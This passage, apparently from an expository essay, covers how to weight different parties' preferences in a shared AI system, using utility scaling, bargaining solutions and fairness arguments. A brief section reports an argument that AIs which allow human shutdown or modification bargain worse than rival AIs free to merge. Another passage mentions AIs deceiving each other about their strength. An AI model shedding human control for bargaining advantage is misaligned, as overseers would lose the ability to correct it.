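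The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, was less convinced. His *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) points out that adding a duplicate option changes the variance. In the example above, adding three duplicates of South's favourite plan would raise South's standard deviation to about 0.30. The favourite would then score 3.35 against 3.40 for a plan that North accepts, and South would lose because its preferred plan was listed too many times. Range scaling passes this test and all the others on which Armstrong found that the methods differ, although he considers it the crudest of them and, like every other method, it leaves some incentive to lie.

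Engineers who average people's preferences have to choose a scale, even if they do not discuss it. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to answer about 40 questions each, comparing possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. An algorithm used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to six objectives, with each person's weights adding up to one. The researchers then averaged these weights, counting every participant equally. Life years gained received 0.37 of the total weight, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance hearts travel 0.04.

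Making each person's weights add up to one amounts to range scaling, if all six objectives could be at their best or their worst together. This scaling gives more influence to participants who care mostly about one objective. If the objectives vary independently and by similar amounts, the utility of someone who values only one of them varies about 2.4 times as much as that of someone who values all six equally. Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging as one of many possible methods. They also recruited from academic communities, so weighting the participants equally did not give equal weight to everyone who needs a heart.

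### Relative utilitarianism

In economics, *relative utilitarianism* is the rule that scales everyone's utility by range and then adds the results with equal weights. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the axioms that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved inconsistent. One of Arrow's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly dropped the part of it that prevents the group from responding to how strongly people feel. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

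A drawback of giving up independence is that adding a plan nobody would ever choose can change how much a party's preferences count. Suppose Isle's utilities run from 0 to 100, and someone adds a plan with a utility of −100 for Isle. Isle's range doubles, so the differences between the other plans count half as much for Isle as before.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, offer a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who can make North's best outcome slightly less likely and its worst slightly more likely, while doing the reverse for South and leaving Isle unaffected. The rate at which the planner will trade North's chances for South's is the relative weight of the two regions. Besides Harsanyi's conditions, they use three axioms. *Separability* requires this rate to depend only on North's and South's own preferences. *Invariance* requires it to stay the same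 if people change their minds only about the value of redundant options, those that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the rest. *Anonymity* requires the planner to treat everyone symmetrically. Together these conditions force the planner to trade one to one.

The first axiom, separability, matters most to small groups because it prevents a planner from giving extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. Harsanyi's theorem allows this extra weight, which Börgers and Choo describe as a possible form of minority protection. They offer their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and do not argue that planners should accept them.

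Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, make an ethical argument for equal weights that needs only one addition to Harsanyi's axioms. Suppose a change matters to only two people, and moves one up the 0-to-1 scale by a distance d and the other down by the same distance. Their addition is that an impartial group must be indifferent to such a change. Since the group maximises a weighted sum, w₁ × d − w₂ × d must be zero, so the two weights are equal. The same reasoning applies to every other pair.

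The proof is short because most of the result follows from the choice of scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they treat people as having equal capacities for well-being even if those capacities differ. Someone whose worst outcome is a dull afternoon and someone whose worst outcome is a painful death both have a scale that runs from 0 to 1. This has the advantage of stopping a person with enormously strong preferences from dominating every decision. But a builder who chooses this scale gives people an equal say without weighing their stakes.

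### The slug and the galaxy

Some builders may prefer to measure gains from the status quo, since nobody expects the worst imaginable outcome to happen. *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013) illustrates the result with a slug that owns at most one leaf and the New Republic, which controls a galaxy. If each party's utility runs from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, the Republic must devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to the slug. Armstrong thinks the Republic would never accept this, and adds that equal weights make little sense when one party combines the preferences of countless individuals.

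Armstrong's alternative gives each party a score of 0 for what it would have without a deal and 1 for what it would have if it also controlled the other's decisions. The Republic could gain only a leaf, so a leaf is worth a full point on its scale but almost nothing on the scale of the slug, which could gain a galaxy. The two scores count equally, so the Republic gets nearly everything.

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose South starts with 70 units and Isle with 5, and each could gain at most what the other has. A unit is worth 1/5 of a point to South and 1/70 to Isle, so South has 14 times as much influence per unit, which is also the ratio of their holdings. If both value every unit alike, the sum is highest when South has all 75, including Isle's original 5. Armstrong intended the method to reflect power, but a builder who chose the same scale because it looked neutral,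 and gave both regions a weight of one, would get the same result unintentionally.

A commenter pointed out that if both parties value resources in this way and Alice starts with slightly more than Carol, Alice ends up with everything. Armstrong replied that parties who do not know whom they will face should accept this risk, because on average they gain more when a deal favours them than they lose when it does not. This is unlikely to reassure Isle, which already knows it faces South.

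### Why count people equally?

The best-known argument for equal weights is Harsanyi's *impartial observer*, which he proposed in 1953, two years before his theorem. The observer has to choose for a society without knowing which of its n members they will be, and has an equal chance of being each. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which is

(1/n) × (person 1's utility) + … + (1/n) × (person n's utility)

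and so gives every person the same weight.

This supports equality between people, not between parties, but how the observer would divide the units among the three regions depends on their projects. If everyone in a region gets the full benefit of its project, as with cleaner air, an observer who values every unit equally has a 60% chance of benefiting from North's project and gives it all 100 units. If residents must divide the benefit, each of North's 60 people gets a sixtieth of every unit and each of Isle's 10 people gets a tenth. The smaller chance of being an islander then exactly cancels the larger share, so the observer is indifferent between the projects.

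The observer also has to compare different people's lives. Karni and Weymark explain that if Harsanyi's observer is certain to be a particular person, the observer must rank outcomes as that person does. This determines how the observer ranks outcomes for an islander, but not whether a ruined harbour is worse for an islander than a cancelled railway is for a northerner. Harsanyi assumed that everyone in the observer's position would make such comparisons the same way. The economics article *Fair Utilitarianism* calls this assumption key and much disputed. Without it, observers may use different scales, and equal weights will again mean different things to different people.

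Political equality is a separate reason for equal weight, and it does not depend on measuring welfare. Citizens in a democracy can vote without showing that they would benefit more than their neighbours. They have an equal say because the same laws bind them all, and because ranking some people's judgement above others' would be insulting. This strongly supports giving North's and Isle's residents one vote each on who governs a shared system, but it gives weaker support for adding up their utilities with equal weights, because a vote records a person's choice and not how much they care about it.

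Eliezer Yudkowsky defended equal weights for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a system that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky argues for including everyone partly because the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who have done nothing to deserve a larger vote. He adds that a project that favours its own members gives everyone else a motive to fight over how it begins.

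Yudkowsky also asks what advice we would give to programmers with abhorrent values, such as terrorists who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt our values would be useless. They might listen to advice that they would also want their enemies to follow, such as including the whole world, and Yudkowsky concludes that we should follow the same advice. The argument works only on people cautious enough to suspect that they are wrong.

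Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that counting everyone is the obvious choice for people to agree on before they know the result. Alice cannot persuade Carol that the system should follow Alice's wishes instead of Bob's, but both might accept a system that includes all three. The proposal covers every living human, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, since living people can still choose to protect them. Who counts equally also depends partly on who could cause trouble. One reason given for leaving out animals is that they are not in a position to sponsor the project or become angry about it. Infants are not either, but Arbital includes them, mainly because ignoring them would be unkind, offend their relatives and complicate a simple boundary.

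### Majorities and intense minorities

Under equal weights, a large group with a mild preference can outvote a small group with an intense one. This is most likely when the procedure records only rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF, when it uses comparisons from many people, is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking. An answer that slightly annoys one rater and frightens another can lose the same number of points from both. They warn that if most raters do not notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

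Defenders of equal weights can reply by measuring how strongly each party cares about an issue. Arbital stresses that coherent extrapolated volition need not work like a majority vote, and refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament whose members can use most of their limited influence on the issues they care about most. A few people who feel strongly about animals could then protect them, provided nobody else gains much from cruelty. Isle could likewise win the late maintenance slot if the system counted hours.

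But intensity also gives power to people who want to do harm. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection to a lottery that would give each person an equal chance of deciding alone if the parliament cannot agree. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand almost everything in return for leaving the others alone. In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that this is enough reason not to use such a lottery as the starting point.

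The majority may have intense and harmful wishes too. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would want to own artificial people as slaves, and would value this so much that no minority could outweigh them. The proposed safeguard lets those who built or supported the project vote on the result, with votes weighted by contribution. If they reject it, the system tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else. If they reject that result too, the system shuts down. This could prevent a catastrophe, but it gives funders and engineers a veto over a process that was supposed to give them no privilege. A guaranteed minimum for every person would address the danger more directly, though the 90% would still have to accept it, and someone would have to decide whether artificial people count.

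### Parties who would lose by joining

A commenter on Arbital's account objected that equal weights are a strange way to avoid conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter argued that if the aim is to prevent a fight, each person should have enough influence to remove any reason to defect. South, for example, would have a reason to defect if it could obtain 40 units alone but was offered only a 30% share of 100.

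One answer is that a shared system may produce much more. A 30% share of 150 units is 45, which South should prefer to its 40. The commenter accepts this reply for people who mostly want comfortable lives, which a rich enough society could give to everyone. It is less convincing when people care about what the world as a whole is like. If South wants a continent kept wild and North wants it settled, more resources will not satisfy both. Equal weights may still be fairest in that case, but South no longer has a self-interested reason to accept them.

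### Voters who can copy themselves

Counting each person equally is relatively stable among humans because human populations change slowly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that digital minds could reproduce much faster, by copying, which would put great strain on the rule of one person, one vote. If a single digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than 16 million of them after 24 days, enough to outvote ten million humans. Under a weighted sum, the copies could end up with all of a fixed pool of resources.

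Weighing stakes instead of counting persons doesn't help, because a million copies that can each suffer have a million times as much at stake as one. Equal weight per region would contain the problem as long as the list of regions stayed fixed, since Isle would have one vote however many minds it hosted. But it would also bring back the inequality between islanders and northerners.

The builders could let all the copies of one mind share a single vote. This is reasonable just after copying, when they want the same things and have had the same life. After ten years apart they might disagree about everything, and each of a thousand copies would still have only a thousandth of a vote. The builders could also limit who may make copies. This protects existing voters, but humans would resent a similar limit on having children. If digital minds have interests that matter, either rule treats some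 of them worse than humans. Without such a rule, though, whoever can afford the most computers can make the most copies and so control the most votes.

### Objections to adding preferences up at all

Some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' doubts about combining preferences concern a single system that tries to satisfy all of humanity. It would have to infer billions of people's preferences and plan production for all of them, while markets and other decentralised arrangements can sometimes reach decisions with exponentially less computation. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, since developers answer to investors and their home governments. They argue that the likely result is a powerful system that serves its creators' values.

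These objections are serious for coherent extrapolated volition, but less so for three regions that share one budget. Another of their reasons applies to groups of any size. People may have no settled view of how to trade one value against another, such as whether a new hospital would make up for the loss of a burial ground. If Isle's residents cannot compare the two, there is no utility number to multiply by a weight, and a system that assigns a number has made the decision for them.

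They do accept that adding up preferences can be a useful procedure. In their view, builders should choose whichever procedure best serves their goals, given limited information, without mistaking its output for the goal itself. Equal averaging might therefore be acceptable for judging whether an answer is clear, but not for deciding whose land to flood.

For the larger questions they prefer negotiated standards, and one test of fairness they consider is whether everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. Someone still has to decide whether a fair start for North, South and Isle treats the three regions as equals, treats their 100 residents as equals, or gives more to those with the most to lose.

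## How bargaining turns power into weights

A party that could do better alone than under equal weights has no reason to accept them. Bargaining theory therefore starts from each party's outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement, and deals with how to divide whatever an agreement adds. A builder can then choose weights for a shared AI system that produce this division, but these weights usually differ from the parties' shares of power.

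### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating and have several ways of doing so. He described their situation by the pairs of utilities they could reach by agreement and the pair they would have without one. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences, bargain equally well and can agree on lotteries.

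Nash looked for a rule that would select one outcome in every such situation and meet four conditions. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) states them in modern terms. *Pareto optimality* requires an outcome that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. *Symmetry* requires equal results when the two parties' positions are interchangeable. *Scale invariance* requires the outcome to stay the same if a party multiplies its utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. *Contraction independence* requires the chosen deal to stay the same if some of the other deals turn out to be impossible.

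Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, it selects the one with the largest *Nash product*:

(party 1's utility − party 1's outside option) × (party 2's utility − party 2's outside option)

To prove this, we use scale invariance to choose scales on which failing to agree is worth (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of gains is worth (1, 1). No attainable pair can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. We then enlarge the attainable set to include every pair that adds up to 2 or less. The enlarged set is symmetric, so its solution must be (1, 1) by Pareto optimality and symmetry. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

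In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the sum of their gains would be higher if Bill kept it (14 + 4 = 18 instead of 17). But the product is higher if Jack gets it (60 instead of 56), because the ball adds 25% to Jack's gain and giving it up takes only 14% off Bill's.

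The product is sensitive to percentage changes, so where the possible deals form a smooth curve, any small move along it from the Nash solution raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. The solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum of the gains, in which each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain at the solution.

### Two factions and a curved frontier

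Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and the welfarists want to end most of the suffering in them. Each side's utility is 0 if it loses and 100 if it wins. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%, their expected utilities from fighting are 20 and 80.

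A compromise can be better for both, because each side can concede what it cares about least. The welfarists might eliminate insects, for example, and keep the large animals that the ecologists most want to preserve. Tomasik represents the best available compromises by the curve

y = 100 − x²/100

where x is the welfarists' utility and y is the ecologists'. Raising x from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists one point, while raising it from 90 to 100 costs them 19.

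The Nash product is (x − 20)(y − 80), which on this curve equals (x − 20)(20 − x²/100). Setting its derivative to zero gives 3x² − 40x − 2000 = 0, so x is 33.3 and y is 88.9. Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain 13.3 points and the ecologists gain 8.9.

The matching weights depend on how many points the ecologists lose when the welfarists gain one more. On this curve the loss is x/50 points. A machine that maximises a weighted sum raises x until this loss equals the welfarists' weight divided by the ecologists' weight. At the Nash solution the loss is two thirds of a point, so the weights are 0.40 for the welfarists and 0.60 for the ecologists. The table compares this result with other ways of settling the dispute, including three rules that the next few pages explain.

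| Rule | Welfarists' utility | Ecologists' utility | Welfarists' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 20 | 80 | – |
| Weights equal to the chances of winning | 12.5 | 98.4 | 0.20 |
| Nash product with exponents 0.2 and 0.8 | 26.2 | 93.1 | 0.34 |
| Equal gains | 30.6 | 90.6 | 0.38 |
| Nash product | 33.3 | 88.9 | 0.40 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 | 0.40 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 75 | 0.50 |

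If the builders use each side's chance of winning as its weight, the welfarists get only 12.5 and would rather fight. Equal weights make the ecologists prefer to fight, because they get only 75. Both sides accept only when x is between 20 and 44.7, so the welfarists' weight must be between roughly 0.29 and 0.47. In the Nash solution, their weight is twice their chance of winning.

A weight and a chance of winning measure different things. The weights set how much of one side's utility the machine will give up for a little more of the other's, while the chance of winning determines how much a side expects in total. Kıbrıs notes that a plain sum of utilities ignores the disagreement point, so it can select a deal that one party would reject.

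The figure of 0.40 also depends on the scales. If the welfarists measured their utility from 0 to 10, their weight would have to be 0.87 to produce the same compromise. The shape of the curve matters too, because it reflects what each side can offer. Tomasik imagines one AI that wants paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. If staples can be made with paperclips inside them, the staple AI can offer to make them that way in return for more than the one-third share its power would seem to justify.

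### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions, because a deal that nobody chooses may still affect what the parties can reasonably ask for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes such deals into account. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The welfarists could gain at most 24.7 points and the ecologists at most 16. Each gets about 55% of its maximum, which is very close to Nash's outcome.

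The two rules can differ more when the options change. Suppose North and South could each gain at most 100, and the best balanced deal gives them 75 each. Both rules select it. An improvement to the system then adds a deal that gives North 100 and South 70, along with every mixture of that deal and the one that gives South 100 and North nothing. For any given gain to North, South can now have at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to 100 for North and 70 for South, which leaves South five points worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 77.

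Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that new options not hurt a party if they leave the other's maximum gain unchanged. This rules out South's loss. The condition is attractive for an AI system that its owners expect to upgrade, because under Nash's rule South could have a reason to block the upgrade.

A simpler rule gives the parties equal gains. Under this rule, no party loses when the options expand, but unlike the other two rules, it requires a common unit of utility.

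### Two places for power

The Nash product already takes account of power through the outside options. Power can enter a second time if the builders raise the gains to unequal exponents, as in the weighted Nash rule that Kıbrıs describes:

(party 1's gain)^p₁ × (party 2's gain)^p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ stand for bargaining power and add up to one. With exponents of 0.2 and 0.8, the welfarists get 26.2 and the ecologists get 93.1. Each side's chance of winning then determines both what it could get by fighting and its share of the gains from peace.

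Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, argue that the same power should govern both what each party gets without a deal and how the parties split the gains from making one. In their example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven euros, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both split the seven euros equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5.

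In Esteban and Sákovics's solution, the stronger sibling first secures the two euros, and the weaker sibling the one euro, that they could get by fighting. That leaves seven euros in dispute. If a fight over those would again favour the stronger sibling by two to one, the siblings can secure part of the seven in the same ratio, and so on until nothing remains. The final shares are 6.67 and 3.33 euros. The weighted Nash rule with exponents of two thirds and one third gives the same result.

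The choice makes a large difference to Isle. Suppose separate systems would waste 60 of the 100 units and the regions would divide the other 40 by power, leaving North with 10, South with 28 and Isle with 2. Nash's rule gives each region a third of the 60 units they save by sharing a system, for totals of 30, 48 and 22. Exponents that match power give totals of 25, 70 and 5. If separate systems would waste only 10 units, Isle's total under Nash's rule would fall from 22 to about 8. A more destructive conflict therefore brings Nash's division closer to equality, whatever the parties' relative power, which Esteban and Sákovics find unappealing.

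The argument works only if the siblings can keep a partial agreement while they fight over the rest. That is plausible in court, but less so for two states racing to build a decisive AI system, because the winner could take back everything it had conceded.

Unequal exponents can also come from differences in patience. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied parties who take turns making offers, and found that the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how the exponents depend on the source of that pressure. If the parties fear that talks will collapse by accident, the exponents are equal, but if delay reduces the value of a deal, the more patient party has the larger exponent. For example, if a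 month's delay reduces the value of a deal by 4% for Isle and 1% for South, their exponents are 0.2 and 0.8.

Aversion to risk also weakens a party's bargaining position. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants a high tariff negotiates with the European Union, which wants a low one. If both are indifferent to risk, they settle on half the maximum tariff. If the country becomes risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum under Nash's rule and to 38% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

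### What happens without a deal

"Outside option" can mean what a party gets if it chooses to walk out, what it gets if an accident ends the talks, or what it gets while the talks drag on. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that these affect the deal differently. In their model, an option to walk out has no effect unless it is better than the deal the party would get anyway.

Suppose North and South are equally patient and receive nothing while they negotiate over how to divide 100 units. Each gets 50. If South could leave and get 30, the split would stay the same, because its threat to leave would not be credible. If it could leave and get 60, South would get 60 and North 40. But suppose instead that the talks could collapse by accident, leaving South with 30 and North with nothing. If the risk of collapse is the main pressure to settle, South gets its 30 plus half of the other 70, or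 65.

In Tomasik's example, fighting is the disagreement point. The result changes if fighting is instead an option that either side can choose at any time, and both sides are equally patient and get nothing while they talk. Without the option to fight, the Nash solution would give the welfarists about 58 and the ecologists about 67. The ecologists can get 80 by fighting, so the welfarists must offer them exactly 80. The welfarists keep 44.7, so the weaker side captures the entire gain from peace. The builders therefore need to know what each side could get and how the talks could fail before they calculate weights.

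The parties may also be able to change their outside options. In a later version of the theory, Nash let each side commit to a threat before bargaining began, and these threats determined the disagreement point.

### Paying instead of weighting

A strong party may accept a smaller weight if the other party pays it. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, describes 100 tokens that Alice can exchange for one cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 each, and Alice gets 50 cents. If they can also pay each other, Bob exchanges all the tokens for $1 billion and pays Alice $500 million. A commenter objected that an equal split of the money gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The author replied that neither can obtain the $1 billion without the other's consent.

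The same approach could make equal weights work for Tomasik's factions. Suppose both sides have plenty of money and value each unit at one point of utility. A machine with equal weights produces the highest possible total, with 50 points for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists. If the welfarists then pay the ecologists 17.5 units, they end up with 32.5 points and the ecologists with 92.5, so each side is 12.5 points better off than if they had fought. The machine can keep equal weights because the payment compensates the ecologists for their power.

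If the parties have enough money to pay each other for concessions, the frontier becomes a straight line, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide. Such payments work badly for parties who would not take money for what they value most. Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise.

### Three or more parties

A deal among three parties can fail even if it gives each of them more than acting alone would, because two of them may do better by leaving together. Suppose North and South could obtain 90 units without Isle, South and Isle could obtain 40 without North, and North and Isle could obtain 16 without South. Nash's rule still gives the regions 30, 48 and 22, because the only alternatives it includes are what each could get alone. North and South together get 78 under that deal, so they would gain 12 by excluding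 Isle.

The *core* is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. Here, Isle can get at most 10 units in the core, the amount it adds to what North and South could obtain without it. The core can be empty. If every pair of regions could obtain 80 units, satisfying all three pairs would take 120, and some pair would always have a reason to leave.

The *Shapley value* gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Isle adds 2 units if it joins first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 6 if it joins after North alone, 12 if it joins after South alone, and 10 in the two orders where it joins last. Isle's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, which is 7.

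| Division | North | South | Isle | North and South together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each region alone | 10 | 28 | 2 | 90 if they cooperate |
| Nash product | 30 | 48 | 22 | 78 |
| Exponents matching power | 25 | 70 | 5 | 95 |
| Shapley value | 36 | 57 | 7 | 93 |

The Shapley value lies in the core in this case, but not always. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a seller with one item and two buyers, one who values it at v and one who values it at 1, where v is more than 1. In the core, the buyer with the higher valuation gets the item for at least 1 and the other buyer gets nothing. The Shapley value gives the other buyer 1/6, because that buyer adds value in some of the orders in which the parties could join. A party in that position can influence the terms but can't insist on a share.

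The Shapley value also assumes that parties can transfer utility to one another without loss. For cases where they cannot, Tomasik points to three rival solutions, which rest on different axioms and may give different divisions. A model of alternating offers does not always single out one division either. In an example from Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, three players divide a cake, and any division can be an equilibrium as long as waiting one round reduces the cake's value to the players by no more than half.

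### AIs that merge instead of fighting

Some writers expect advanced AIs to settle their conflicts by combining their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each lacks some of the other's information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working towards the same ends. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, since two AIs could create a third to act for both.

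LessWrong's *Value handshakes* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's story in which a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. In a war, either could lose everything, both would spend resources on weapons, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. *Values handshakes*, a page on the same idea, suggests that the two AIs could predict the outcome instead of fighting. If they agree that one has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%, they could merge into an AI that holds both sets of values in proportion to each side's strength.

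Dividing the matter 60/40 would give each AI what it could expect from a war that used up none of it. Setting the weights "in proportion", at 0.6 and 0.4, would not produce that division if each AI values each extra unit of matter as much as the last. A machine with those weights would make only paperclips, just as population weights gave North all 100 units, and the thumbtack AI would do better to fight.

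Real wars destroy resources, which changes the terms of the bargain. If war would destroy half of the 100 units whoever won, fighting would be worth 30 to the paperclip AI and 20 to the thumbtack AI, and the Nash solution would give them 55 and 45. Suppose instead that only a paperclip victory would destroy half. Fighting would then be worth 30 to the paperclip AI and 40 to the thumbtack AI, and the Nash solution would give them 45 and 55. The thumbtack AI would get the larger share, even though it would probably lose the war, because the paperclip AI's victory would destroy half the units.

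Some AIs could not agree on any fixed weights. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each get a utility of 1 if their item fills at least 60% of the accessible universe and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, and an even split would satisfy neither. A merged AI that maximised a weighted sum would pursue whichever goal offered more weighted utility, so the other AI would refuse to merge. The two AIs could instead hold a lottery and then build an AI that serves only the winner.

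The two sides must also have similar expectations about who would win a war, though they can disagree somewhat. In Tomasik's example, if the ecologists put their own chance of winning at 80% and the welfarists put theirs at 40%, a compromise worth 82.4 to the ecologists and 42 to the welfarists would still satisfy both. If the welfarists put their chance at 45%, no compromise would. Tomasik mentions that each side may also have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. Supporters of the merger idea make the strong assumption that superintelligent AIs could predict wars accurately and trust one another enough to merge, even though they are rivals with secrets.

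Human control could be another obstacle to merging. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seems unable to merge with one that does not. If merging is a large advantage, developers who keep their AI under such control may leave it in a weaker bargaining position than rival AIs that are free to merge.

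## Whether power should set the weights

The main argument for giving powerful parties more weight is that a joint system may not be built without them. A strong party can refuse to take part, as South could if it ran its own data centres. Equal weights are worthless to Isle if they drive South away, because a system that is never built helps nobody. So each party whose consent the project needs must get at least its outside option.

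Both premises hold for rival states, but not in every case. A treaty could stop South from building alone, and a public chatbot goes ahead even if one dissatisfied user leaves. The second premise also does not account for outsiders, who may be better off if the system is never built.

### What feasibility leaves open

The argument limits the weights, and Tomasik's two factions could accept a fairly wide range of weights. For North, South and Isle, the limits depend on how much the regions would lose by separating. Suppose first that separate systems would waste 60 of the 100 units, leaving North with 10, South with 28 and Isle with 2. As pairs, North and South could again obtain 90 units, South and Isle 40, and North and Isle 16. Then suppose that separate systems would waste only 10 units, leaving the regions with 22.5, 63 and 4.5.

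| Division (North, South, Isle) | 60 wasted: does every region gain by joining? | 60 wasted: is every pair content to stay? | 10 wasted: does every region gain by joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per region (33, 33, 33) | Yes | No | No |
| Equal per person (60, 30, 10) | Yes | Yes, barely | No |
| By power (25, 70, 5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the regions would lose a lot by separating, South can accept a division by population, which gives it 30 units instead of 28. It may hold out for more, but it can't claim that joining would leave it worse off. When the regions would lose little by separating, every feasible division is close to their shares of power.

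Tomasik makes a stronger claim, that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", whatever people feel about fairness and democracy. As a prediction, this is roughly right, because a party with a better outside option can usually get better terms. But the weights need not match the parties' power, as the Nash solution to Tomasik's example showed. Tomasik also doesn't claim that such terms are fair. People can count every organism equally when they decide what to bargain for and still end up with a compromise that favours the more powerful parties.

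We can conclude that builders *ought* to weight the parties by power only if we also assume that nobody has a just claim to more than the strong will concede. That assumption is hard to believe. A family may be wise to pay a ransom, and may have no better choice, but the kidnapper has no right to the money. In the same way, builders can be excused for accepting South's terms if no others are feasible, but this doesn't show that South was entitled to them. Nor does it give builders a reason to offer South more than it takes to secure its consent.

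### Threat advantage

In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite tried to derive a fair division from bargaining theory. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each spoils the other's music if both play at once, so they have to divide their evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities.

| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
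|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Nobody | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both at once | 0 | 1/9 |

If they fail to agree, both play. This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who dislikes silence even more. Because a breakdown hurts Matthew less, he has a *threat advantage* and can press for better terms. Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings out of 43. With the same utilities, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give him 7 out of 11, and the Nash rule would give him 13 out of 14.

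Only part of Matthew's lead comes from the threat of noise. If failing to agree meant silence instead, the Nash rule would still give him about 69% of the evenings, because Luke quite enjoys listening to him and so loses less by giving up an evening.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example to criticize this method. Suppose Matthew plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls replied, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

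Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how self-interested people sometimes behave, but he objected to taking people's existing preferences and positions as given when deciding what is fair. In his alternative, people first agree on principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in circumstances they cannot foresee, so each has reason to choose as if an enemy would assign their place. In a later and broader statement, quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. These include political power and wealth as well as threats.

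A defender of power weights can reply that Luke has to deal with the actual Matthew, who may not care which principles he would have accepted in advance. Rawls also assumed that people were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others, and South and Isle are not. These are good reasons to expect unequal parties to end up with unfair terms, but they don't make those terms any fairer.

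### Justice as mutual advantage

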